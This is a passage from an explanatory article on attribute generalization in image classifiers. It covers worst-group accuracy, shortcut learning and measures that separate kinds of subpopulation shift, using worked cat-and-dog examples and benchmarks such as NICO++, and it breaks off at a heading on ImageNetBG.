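# Attribute generalization: how classifiers handle subgroups that are absent from their training data

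## Subgroups, attributes and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Attribute generalization is a mismatch between a classifier's training data and the data it later has to handle, in which some recognizable subgroup of the later data, such as one kind of animal against one kind of background, has no training examples. It is a type of subpopulation shift, in which both sets of data contain the same subgroups but in different shares. In attribute generalization, at least one subgroup's share of the training data is zero. Such gaps are hard to avoid because no training set covers everything. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry pointed out in *BREEDS* (2020) that a driverless car will encounter weather, and a medical classifier diagnostic set-ups, that were missing from its training data.

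### A classifier for cats and dogs

A classifier might be trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs that each show one animal indoors, on grass or in snow. The correct answer, cat or dog, is the label, often also called the class. The setting is an attribute, meaning a property of the input other than its label. Each combination of a label and an attribute value defines a subgroup, so two labels and three settings make six subgroups. In this example, the training data consists of 2,000 photographs: 800 of cats indoors, 200 of cats on grass, none of cats in snow, 200 of dogs indoors, 700 of dogs on grass and 100 of dogs in snow.

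The example is invented, but *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a real collection of cat and dog photographs in which the cats are more often indoors and the dogs more often outdoors, although even its smallest subgroup has 196 training images. Attributes can also be something other than backgrounds. In a chest X-ray, the label may be pneumonia and the attribute the patient's sex; Nadis, in *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, describes a sample with 100 male pneumonia patients and no female ones. An input can also have several attributes. In the model in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), each example has N two-valued attributes, one of which always agrees with the label, so there are 2^N subgroups. Ten attributes make 1,024 subgroups, and only a very large or very carefully collected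 dataset would include examples from all of them.

Yang and colleagues treat each input as produced by its attributes and its core features, which are the parts that determine the label whatever the attributes are. For cats and dogs, core features might include the muzzle and ears. A classifier that relied only on core features would still recognize a cat in snow. The division is a modelling assumption, because photographs don't come with their core features marked and people decide which rule they want the classifier to follow.

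### Training, validation and testing

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of it, such as ones trained with different learning rates or stopped at different times. They use the test set only for the final measurement.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), works as follows. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Training then searches for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

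$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i))$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. Every photograph counts equally, so the 800 cats indoors weigh eight times as much as the 100 dogs in snow. Cats in snow do not enter the sum.

This objective does not favour core features over other features that lower the loss. In the training data above, every image with snow shows a dog, and a classifier can exploit that. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut because it performs well on data like the training data and fails under other conditions. They train a small network to separate stars from moons, using images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes, so its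 accuracy drops to that of random guessing when the positions change. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so the network could not have learned from them which rule its makers intended.

The usual way of testing does not expose this, because developers split one pool of data at random, which gives the training and test sets the same distribution. If the pool has no cats in snow, the test set has none either, and a classifier that labels every snowy photograph "dog" gets all of them right. To study attribute generalization, researchers have to build a test set that includes subgroups missing from the training set.

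Few image classifiers are trained from scratch. The dominant design, according to *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), combines a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), with a smaller head, which turns the features into an answer for the task. Many developers take a backbone that someone else has trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own examples. Others leave the backbone unchanged and train only the head. Here, "the training data" means only the 2,000 photographs collected for the task, although the backbone's earlier training may have included any number of photographs of cats in snow.

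### The same subgroups in different shares

A little notation makes the mismatch exact. Let $g$ stand for a subgroup and $P_g$ for the distribution of photographs within it, that is, for what dogs on grass typically look like. The training data is then a mixture of subgroups with shares $\alpha_g$, and the test data is a mixture of the same subgroups with shares $\beta_g$:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g \qquad\qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

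The shares in $\alpha$ and in $\beta$ each add up to 1. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.40 for cats indoors, 0.35 for dogs on grass, 0.10 each for cats on grass and dogs indoors, 0.05 for dogs in snow and 0 for cats in snow. A subpopulation shift is any difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In attribute generalization, at least one subgroup is absent from the training data ($\alpha_g = 0$) but present in the test data ($\beta_g > 0$).

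The notation assumes that $P_g$ is the same in training and test data. Dogs on grass may become rarer or more common, but they still look like the dogs on grass in the training set. The assumption seldom holds exactly in real data, since cameras and habits change too. Terminology also varies. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, uses the same two mixtures but calls the components domains. It separates subpopulation shift from domain generalization, which is what much of the literature calls the setting where test data comes from domains outside the training set.

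Developers do not know $\beta$ when they train, a point that *Mind the GAP* (2024) makes part of the definition. They could guess it, or they could prepare for the worst. The second course leads to the worst-group objective, which asks for the classifier whose loss is smallest under the least favourable shares:

$$\min_f \; \max_{\beta} \; \sum_g \beta_g L_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

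Here $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of classifier $f$ on subgroup $g$. The two sides are equal because the sum on the left is a weighted average of the subgroup losses, so it can't exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest one when $\beta$ puts all its weight on that subgroup. Minimizing the worst-case loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimizing the largest subgroup loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this objective into a training method for neural networks, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a work on medical imaging, still treats it as canonical. The objective covers every mixture of the known groups, even one in which every photograph shows a cat in snow. Sagawa and colleagues chose these mixtures partly because broader sets of possible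 test distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, which guard against cases that nobody expects to meet. Their method estimates each $L_g$ from that group's training examples. For cats in snow, $L_g$ is still well defined, but the training set contains no examples from which to estimate it.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Losses are convenient for training, while results usually come as accuracies, the percentage of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the test subgroup where the classifier does worst. Suppose that the cat and dog classifier produces these results on 1,000 test photographs:

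| Subgroup | Training photographs | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 800 | 400 | 392 | 98.0% |
| Cats on grass | 200 | 150 | 135 | 90.0% |
| Cats in snow | 0 | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 200 | 150 | 138 | 92.0% |
| Dogs on grass | 700 | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| Dogs in snow | 100 | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% |

The average accuracy is 946 out of 1,000, or 94.6%, but the worst-group accuracy is 35%, because the classifier labels 13 of the 20 cats in snow as dogs. Random guessing would be right on about 50% of them. Those 13 mistakes lower the average by only 1.3 percentage points because cats in snow make up 2% of the test set. If $\beta$ gave all six subgroups equal shares, the same classifier would average 85.1%.

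Gaps of this size occur in practice, even where every subgroup has some training examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, in which 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. For a second network, trained to recognize blond hair in the celebrity portraits of CelebA, with gender as the attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the training images in every subgroup, but they generalized poorly from the rare images to new ones of the same kind.

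An average score can hide poor performance on subgroups even when the test data comes from new conditions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the common finding that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. They showed that pooling very different unfamiliar examples into one score can by itself produce this pattern.

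Worst-group accuracy is noisy when subgroups are small. One more correctly classified cat in snow would raise it from 35% to 40%. It also requires an attribute label for every test image. When those labels are missing, Yang and colleagues use worst-class accuracy, which treats each class as one group. In the table, that is the accuracy on all cats, 93.7% (534 of 570), which again hides the failure in snow. How much this matters depends on the test set. Two of the three datasets on which they study attribute generalization lack attribute labels, but every test image in them shows an unfamiliar background or an unfamiliar kind of animal, so no easy, familiar images raise the score.

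High worst-group accuracy does not guarantee good performance on other measures. Yang and colleagues compared it with worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any label. (Precision for "cat" is the share of the photographs the classifier labels "cat" that really show cats.) Across the models they trained on representative datasets, one measure tended to fall as the other rose. That tradeoff would be serious in medical diagnosis, where a classifier could miss fewer patients in its weakest subgroup but raise more false alarms.

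### Where the question came from

Research on shortcuts and research on rare subgroups both led to the question of how classifiers handle subgroups absent from their training data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used photographs from twenty camera traps and reported that classifiers trained to recognize animals at some sites did poorly at new ones. It also included examples of cows that a recognition system detected in an Alpine pasture but missed on a beach. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets hidden within a single diagnostic label. In 2020, Santurkar and colleagues asked how well models handle subpopulations they have never seen, such as Dalmatians after training on poodles and terriers, and called this a relatively neglected form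 of subpopulation shift. The name "attribute generalization" comes from SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues that tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and covered attribute generalization alongside spurious correlations, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

Yang and colleagues describe attribute generalization as "harder but more ubiquitous in real data" and count it among the more challenging shifts. In an interview with Nadis, Yang said that nothing the team did to the network improved attribute generalization, "and we don't yet know how to address that." Calling it the hardest subpopulation shift of all on this basis would conflate how badly classifiers do on a subgroup they have never seen with how little the known training methods help them. Classifiers could be fairly accurate under a shift even if every attempt to improve their accuracy failed.

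## Four kinds of subpopulation shift and how to tell them apart

Yang and colleagues use one formula to define all four shifts in their benchmark. It splits the evidence for a label into three terms, one each for the core features, the attributes and how common the label is.

### Three terms in every prediction

The formula starts from $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that photograph $x$ has label $y$. Bayes' theorem rewrites it as

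$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)} \cdot P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of all photographs that have label $y$. The fraction is how likely the photograph is among those with label $y$, divided by how likely it is among all photographs. If the photograph is 1.5 times as likely among cat photographs as among all photographs, the probability of "cat" is 1.5 times $P(\text{cat})$.

The next step replaces $x$ with its two parts, the core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and the attributes $a$:

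$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)} \cdot P(y)$$

The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule above and below the line gives the three terms:

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

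The core-feature term is large when the muzzle and ears are typical of the label. The attribute term is large when the setting is more common with this label than among similar-looking animals in general. The class term is the label's share of the data. Yang and colleagues assume that the core-feature term is the same in training and test data, so a shift can change only the other two terms.

It is easier to calculate with odds, because the denominators are the same for cats and dogs and cancel out. If cats also look the same in every setting, and so do dogs, then $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is just $P(a \mid y)$, the share of that animal's photographs with that setting:

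$$\frac{P(\text{cat} \mid x)}{P(\text{dog} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{cat})}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{dog})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid \text{cat})}{P(a \mid \text{dog})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{dog})}$$

The core features of a blurry photograph might favour "dog" by 4 to 1. When settings and labels are balanced, the last two ratios are 1, so the animal is a dog with probability 80%.

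### The four shifts on 1,000 photographs

Each of four invented training sets of 1,000 photographs shows one shift in isolation. The test data is balanced in every case, and for attribute generalization it also includes photographs taken in snow.

| Shift | Cats indoors | Cats on grass | Dogs indoors | Dogs on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
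| Class imbalance | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute generalization | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In a spurious correlation, an attribute value is much more common with one label than in general, but only in the training data. Formally, $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$, while the two are equal in the test data. In the table, 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs are indoors, so an indoor setting multiplies the odds of "cat" by 9. If the blurry photograph was taken indoors, the odds rise from ¼ to ¼ × 9 = 2.25, which gives "cat" a probability of 69% and changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat".

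Class imbalance skews the class term because one label is much more common than another in training, $P_{\text{train}}(y) \gg P_{\text{train}}(y')$, but not in testing. With 900 cats and 100 dogs, the class ratio is 9, so the blurry photograph is again 69% likely to be a cat, but now in either setting.

Attribute imbalance means that one attribute value is much more common than another within a label: $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P_{\text{train}}(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) argues against methods that correct only for rare classes, because balancing the classes does not remove attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues place this shift in the attribute term too, and expect it to make a classifier less confident when the attribute value is rare.

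The worked counts do not support this. Indoor settings make up 90% of the photographs of both animals, and grass 10% of both, so the attribute ratio is 1 everywhere and the blurry photograph remains 80% likely to be a dog. The inequality that defines attribute imbalance also holds within each animal in the spurious-correlation row, so it does not distinguish the two shifts. The damage in the pure case must have another source, which may be that the classifier learns less about how animals look on grass because it trains on 900 indoor photographs and only 100 on grass. The formula describes exact probabilities and does not account for the number of training examples.

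In attribute generalization, $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute value that has a positive probability in the test data. The classes may or may not be balanced. In the table, no cats or dogs appear in snow, so the attribute ratio for snow is 0/0, which is undefined. The training distribution therefore gives no guidance on how to weigh snow, and only the core features can guide the classification. If the table had dogs in snow but no cats, as in the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, the ratio would be 0, and the formula would rule out "cat" for any snow photograph whose core features left any doubt.

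### Measuring the shifts

Yang and colleagues use simple statistics to estimate how strong each shift is in a dataset. For imbalance they use entropy, which measures how evenly a quantity is spread over its possible values. For the attribute $A$,

$$H(A) = -\sum_a P(a) \log_2 P(a)$$

Two equally common values give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split gives 0.469 bits. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of values that occur gives the normalized entropy, which is 1 for an even spread and lower for an uneven one. The same calculation on the labels $Y$ measures class imbalance.

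For spurious correlation they use mutual information, $I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) - H(A,Y)$, which says how much knowing the setting reveals about the label. They normalize it as well:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

It is 0 when the setting reveals nothing about the label and 1 when each determines the other. In the spurious-correlation row of the table, settings and labels each have an entropy of 1 bit and the four subgroups together have 1.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits, and so is its normalized value, since the denominator is 2. The other rows work out as follows:

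| Shift | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy of settings | Normalized entropy of labels | Test subgroup absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Attribute imbalance | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | No |
| Class imbalance | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | No |
| Attribute generalization | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The first three measures clearly separate the first three shifts. For attribute generalization, they are 0, 1 and 1, the same values they would have if the test data had no snow and there were no shift. This is because they use only the training data, which has no snow, and their normalization counts only the settings that occur there.

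Adding one photograph of a cat in snow and one of a dog in snow to the 1,000 photographs would raise the number of settings to three and lower their normalized entropy from 1 to 0.64. The dataset would then look strongly imbalanced, although two photographs could teach a classifier little about snow. This is one reason to treat an absent attribute value as the extreme case of a rare one, as *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) does.

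Yang and colleagues instead add a yes-or-no check for whether the test data contains any subgroup that the training data lacks. This check requires a list of the test subgroups, which developers may not have when they train the classifier.

The same problem occurs in a real dataset, NICO++, which is one of the 12 in the benchmark and has 60 classes of objects and six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. Yang and colleagues took every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images out of the training set and kept those images for validation and testing. The training set still has a normalized mutual information of 0.04, and normalized entropies of 0.96 for the contexts and 0.98 for the classes. By those figures alone, it would seem to be one of the best-balanced datasets in the benchmark.

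Normalized mutual information can mislead in other ways. In CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital system and 90% of the healthy patients from another. The cats and dogs follow the same 90–10 pattern, but the measure is 0.13 for the X-rays and 0.53 for the animals. Healthy patients far outnumber pneumonia patients, so there is little uncertainty about the label to begin with, and knowing the hospital can't reduce it by much. When one class is rare, the value can therefore be low even if the association is strong. The measure also ignores how easily a classifier can detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues point out that a model cannot use a correlation with an attribute it cannot readily infer from the input, although they expect backgrounds and words to be easy to infer.

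### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on core features keeping their meaning between training and testing. That is plausible when only the background changes, but much less so when the animal itself is unfamiliar, such as a Dalmatian after training on poodles and terriers, because a new breed can change the features that mark a dog. Yang and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say what the "attribute" is in Living17, their dataset of unfamiliar kinds of animals, but they still count it as attribute generalization.

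Even with ordinary backgrounds, the core-feature term is not quite constant, because its denominator, $P(x_{\text{core}})$, depends on the class shares. For features found only in cats, the term is 2 when half the photographs show cats and about 1.1 when 90% do. $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)$, which describes how each animal looks, can stay fixed, and the calculation with odds requires only that it does.

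A deeper difficulty is that standard training may learn a shortcut even when the core features fully determine the label. A sharp photograph of a cat shows a cat in any setting, so the setting adds no information about the label, and the attribute term for the correct label is 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that many tasks are like this, including hair colour in CelebA, where the visible hair determines the label. The best possible classifier for such training data would ignore the shortcut. In a simple linear task, however, the paper shows that maximizing the margin (the gap between the examples and the boundary separating the classes) leads to shortcut learning, whereas classifiers that give every example the same margin use only the stable feature.

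The attribute term therefore explains why a shortcut is useful when the core features are unclear, as in the blurry photograph. If a network relies on the setting even when the animal is in plain view, the reason lies in how the network learns, which the formula does not describe.

With several attributes, Yang and colleagues also assume that these are independent of one another, both in general and once the label and core features are known. The attribute term then becomes a product with one factor per attribute:

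$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} = \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a_i \mid x_{\text{core}})}$$

Real attributes often occur together. For example, "grass" and "outdoor" are both contexts in NICO++, and most grass is outdoors. In the spurious-correlation example, suppose that every indoor photograph has artificial light and every photograph taken on grass has daylight. Setting and light would each favour "cat" by 9 to 1 indoors, and multiplying the two ratios would give 81 to 1. But the light adds no information once the setting is known, so the correct ratio is still 9 to 1. For the blurry photograph, this double counting would raise the probability of "cat" from 69% to 95%.

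The benchmark avoids this problem by using a single attribute per dataset. For its X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, for example, it combines three categories of race and two of gender into one attribute with six values. Race and gender then don't have to be independent, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of subgroups and makes empty ones more likely. Yang and colleagues list the use of only one attribute as a limitation, because earlier work found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

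The check for absent subgroups is deliberately crude. It would give the same "yes" for a test set with one photograph in snow, a test set entirely in snow, and a test set of thermal images. The answer also depends on how finely people divide the attribute. If they list "lawn" separately from "grass", garden photographs contain an absent subgroup for a classifier trained on meadows, although the change is slight. The check doesn't measure how far the new photographs are from the old ones, which matters a great deal when a classifier has to extend what it learned.

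### Mixed shifts in real datasets

Real datasets often combine shifts. Yang and colleagues mark six of their 12 datasets as having more than one. Waterbirds, which shows birds on land and water backgrounds, has a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Its normalized mutual information is 0.67, the highest in the benchmark, and its normalized entropies are 0.82 for backgrounds and 0.78 for bird types. NICO++ combines attribute generalization with attribute and class imbalance, though both imbalances are mild.

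The other two datasets marked for attribute generalization, ImageNetBG and Living17, aren't marked for any other shift. This is weak evidence that they have no other shift. Their classes are perfectly balanced, but they have no attribute labels, so attribute imbalance and spurious correlation can't be measured.

Choosing a main shift also takes judgement. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Yang and colleagues mark the dataset only for attribute imbalance, although they describe negation words as highly correlated with contradiction, which sounds like a spurious correlation. The figures support their choice, because the normalized mutual information is only 0.04, while the more common attribute value is 86 percentage points ahead of the rarer one. When they compare training methods, they assign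 each dataset to its dominant shift, so an average for "attribute generalization" includes the effects of any other problems in NICO++.

*Mind the GAP* adopts this scheme but defines only spurious correlations, attribute shifts and class shifts, because its datasets combine those three. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) study combinations of shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Their real examples include iWildCam, in which the test images come from camera traps not seen in training and some animals appear in far more images than others.

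Their synthetic example of a spurious correlation shows how the categories can overlap. In the training data, all the squares are red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue, while the test data contains every combination. Shape and colour are perfectly correlated in training, so their normalized mutual information is 1. But six of the nine combinations have no training examples, so the example also meets the criterion for absent subgroups. A perfect spurious correlation is therefore also a case of attribute generalization, at least on the broad definition that counts any empty subgroup.

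### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) classifies the same shifts without naming any attributes. It also separates the features that determine the label from all the others, denoted $z$. Diversity shift comes from values of $z$ that occur in only the training data or only the test data. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but have a different relationship with the labels in each.

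Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for those in the test data. Let $S$ contain the values of $z$ found in only one of the two, and $T$ the values found in both. With sums in place of the original integrals, since settings are separate categories, the two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in S} |p(z) - q(z)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|$$

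Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the influence of values that are rare in either set. Ye and colleagues assume that the labels have the same shares in training and testing, and reweight the data where they do not. Applied to the four sets of 1,000 photographs, with cats and dogs equally common in every test setting, the measures give:

| Training data | Settings in the test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
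|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Half indoors, half on grass | 0 | 0.40 |
| Attribute imbalance | Half indoors, half on grass | 0 | 0 |
| Class imbalance, after reweighting | Half indoors, half on grass | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute generalization | A third each indoors, on grass and in snow | 0.17 | 0 |
| Attribute generalization | All in snow | 1 | 0 |

Diversity shift detects the snow, which the entropies do not, and it increases with snow's share of the test data. It doesn't measure how much the new images differ from the training data, since thermal images with the same share would score the same. Neither measure detects attribute imbalance, because grass occurs in both sets and is equally common with cats and dogs. They also don't detect class imbalance, because the reweighting removes it before the measurement. Only the scheme of Yang and colleagues captures these two imbalances.

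The schemes also classify some empty subgroups differently. In the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, the training data has dogs in snow but no cats in snow. Yang and colleagues would call this attribute generalization. Ye and colleagues would call it a correlation shift, because snow occurs in both sets and only its relationship with the labels changes, from 100% dogs in training to 80% in testing. Their diversity shift matches attribute generalization only when the attribute value is missing for every label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) likewise describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space that training never covered, while the process that generates the data stays the same.

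The *OoD-Bench* measures have the practical advantage of needing no attribute labels. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, so it learns features that differ between the two. They then estimate each set's density in the space of those features. Regions where either density is close to zero count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. The method does need test images and their class labels, whereas the entropies and mutual information need only training data with attribute labels.

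To check the method, they used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is associated with their label. Reversing that association between training and testing gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. Keeping the association but adding blue, a colour absent from training, to the test digits gave a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift. The method can also find shifts that people can't see. ImageNet-V2, an imitation of the ImageNet collection that looks almost identical to it, had an estimated correlation shift of 0.49.

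The estimates are less reliable on some real data. The camera-trap photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* had a diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0, as expected for new locations. But for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with an error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1. On PACS, whose images range from photographs to sketches, one estimate with a different network reached 2.68.

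Ye and colleagues warn that neither measure indicates how difficult a dataset is, and their results illustrate this. With standard training, a network classified 94.7% of the Camelyon17 test images correctly, although that dataset had the highest estimated diversity shift. On the camera-trap photographs, which had a slightly lower estimate, accuracy was 42.6%. Camelyon17 has two classes and the camera-trap set has ten, so part of the gap comes from the task rather than the shift.

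## Three things that unseen can mean

The formal definition of attribute generalization requires $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for an attribute value that occurs in the test data, but leaves unclear whether this must hold for one label or for all of them. Yang and colleagues describe the attributes as "totally missing" from the training data, which suggests all of them. Their check for absent subgroups is broader, because it counts a dataset as having one if any single combination of label and attribute value is empty. Living17 is a third case, because its test images show kinds of animals that don't appear in the training data.

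### Dogs on grass, snow and terriers

A missing pairing consists of a label and an attribute value that each occur in training but never together. Suppose that a training set has 333 photographs of cats indoors, 333 of cats on grass and 334 of dogs indoors. Dogs and grass each appear in hundreds of photographs, but no photograph shows a dog on grass.

An attribute value is missing when no training example has it, whatever the example's label. For example, none of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier balanced set show snow. Each missing value leaves one subgroup per label without training examples, so if snow is missing, two subgroups are empty in a task with cats and dogs, and 60 are empty in a task with 60 classes.

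A missing subclass is a kind of object that falls under a known label but has no examples in the training data. The 500 dogs in the balanced set might all be poodles and beagles, half of them indoors and half on grass. A table of labels and settings would show no gap, even though the classifier has never trained on a terrier.

| Case | Absent from training | Related photographs in training | Evidence they give about the absent ones |
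|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pairing | Dogs on grass | Dogs indoors, cats on grass | The animal favours "dog", the setting "cat" |
| Missing attribute value | Cats and dogs in snow | Cats and dogs indoors and on grass | The animal favours the right label, the setting neither |
| Missing subclass | Terriers | Poodles and beagles | As much as terriers resemble other dogs more than cats |

The definition covers a missing subclass only if breed counts as an attribute, so that $P_{\text{train}}(\text{terrier} \mid \text{dog}) = 0$. But breed is an odd attribute, because Yang and colleagues describe attributes as properties that are not specific to a label. Cats and dogs can both sit on grass, but no cat is a terrier. A terrier's muzzle, ears and coat are also the features a classifier should use to recognize it as a dog. If breed counts as a core feature instead, the definition conditions on core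 features that never occur in training, so the probability is undefined rather than zero.

### A missing pairing brings a spurious correlation

In the training set without dogs on grass, every photograph with grass shows a cat. If settings and labels were independent, the share of dogs on grass would be the share of dogs times the share of grass, or 0.334 × 0.333. That would be about 111 photographs, but the set has none. The same reasoning applies to any missing pairing whose label and attribute value both occur in training. The product of their shares is positive, so an empty subgroup always means that the two are correlated.

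Normalized mutual information measures how strong the correlation is. The settings have an entropy of 0.918 bits, the labels 0.919 bits and the three subgroups together 1.585 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.918 + 0.919 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits, which normalizes to 2 × 0.252 / 1.837, or about 0.27. This is roughly half of the 0.53 for the earlier set with 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs indoors. Balancing the classes, with 250 cats indoors, 250 cats on grass and 500 dogs indoors, would strengthen the correlation, raising the value to 0.34.

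If the blurry photograph whose core features favour "dog" by 4 to 1 was taken indoors, the animal remains 80% likely to be a dog, because there are almost as many cats as dogs indoors. If it was taken on grass, the formula rules out "dog", just as it ruled out cats in snow. A network doesn't apply the formula exactly, but the rule "grass means cat" is right for all 333 training photographs to which it applies. The rule doesn't decide the other 667, and to label those correctly the network has to learn something about the animals. When the correlation is perfect, as in the example in which all squares are red and all hearts blue, the network doesn't have to learn anything about the core features.

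The correlation weakens as the number of classes grows. In a table of 60 classes and six contexts, where one subgroup is empty and the rest are equal in size, the normalized mutual information is about 0.001. Grass then rules out only one class and leaves 59, so it does little to predict the right one. The training data is still as misleading as before for the class that grass rules out, but this has little effect on a measure averaged over the whole table.

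A missing attribute value creates no such correlation, since nothing in the training photographs links snow with either animal. A network will still respond to snow, perhaps because white ground resembles a pale carpet, but it is hard to predict which animal it will mistake for the other.

### NICO++: pairings with too few photographs

For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of 80 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects. All the classes share ten contexts, and each has ten more of its own. The team searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded more than a million images and kept about 232,000 on which two annotators agreed.

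Yang and colleagues use a part of the dataset with 60 classes and six contexts, which gives 360 possible subgroups. Their threshold is 75 images because they set aside 25 images from each subgroup for validation and 50 for testing, and use the rest for training. A subgroup with fewer than 75 images can't fill both sets, so it has no images left for training.

These gaps are missing pairings of animal and context. All six contexts must occur in the dataset, because their entropy is 2.47 bits and five contexts could reach at most $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A classifier that never trains on some animal in water will still train on other animals in water. At least 11 of the 360 subgroups must be incomplete, because full quotas of 50 images each would give 18,000 test images and the test set has only 17,483.

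In NICO++, pairings with training examples also contribute 50 test images each, so the subgroup with the worst accuracy is not necessarily a missing one. The missing pairings are those for which the search produced the fewest usable photographs, probably because people seldom see or photograph such scenes. These images may be unusual in other ways too, which could help explain why a classifier does badly on them.

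The original tests by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between missing contexts and missing pairings. Two tests withheld four contexts from every class. Standard training averaged 77.6% and 79.1% accuracy, which was 7.9 and 7.2 percentage points below a network trained on other images from the test conditions. In another test, each class had its own selection of training contexts, so a context withheld from one class could be common with another. Standard training reached 74.2%, and the gap grew to 10.4 points. In a variant, the contexts that dominated training never appeared in testing, which removed the strongest misleading correlations, and the gap was 8.2 points. The gaps fall in the order one would expect if missing pairings do additional harm through spurious correlations. But the tests used different training and test images, so differences of two or three points between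 the gaps are only suggestive.

### ImageNetBG: objects on borrowed backgrounds

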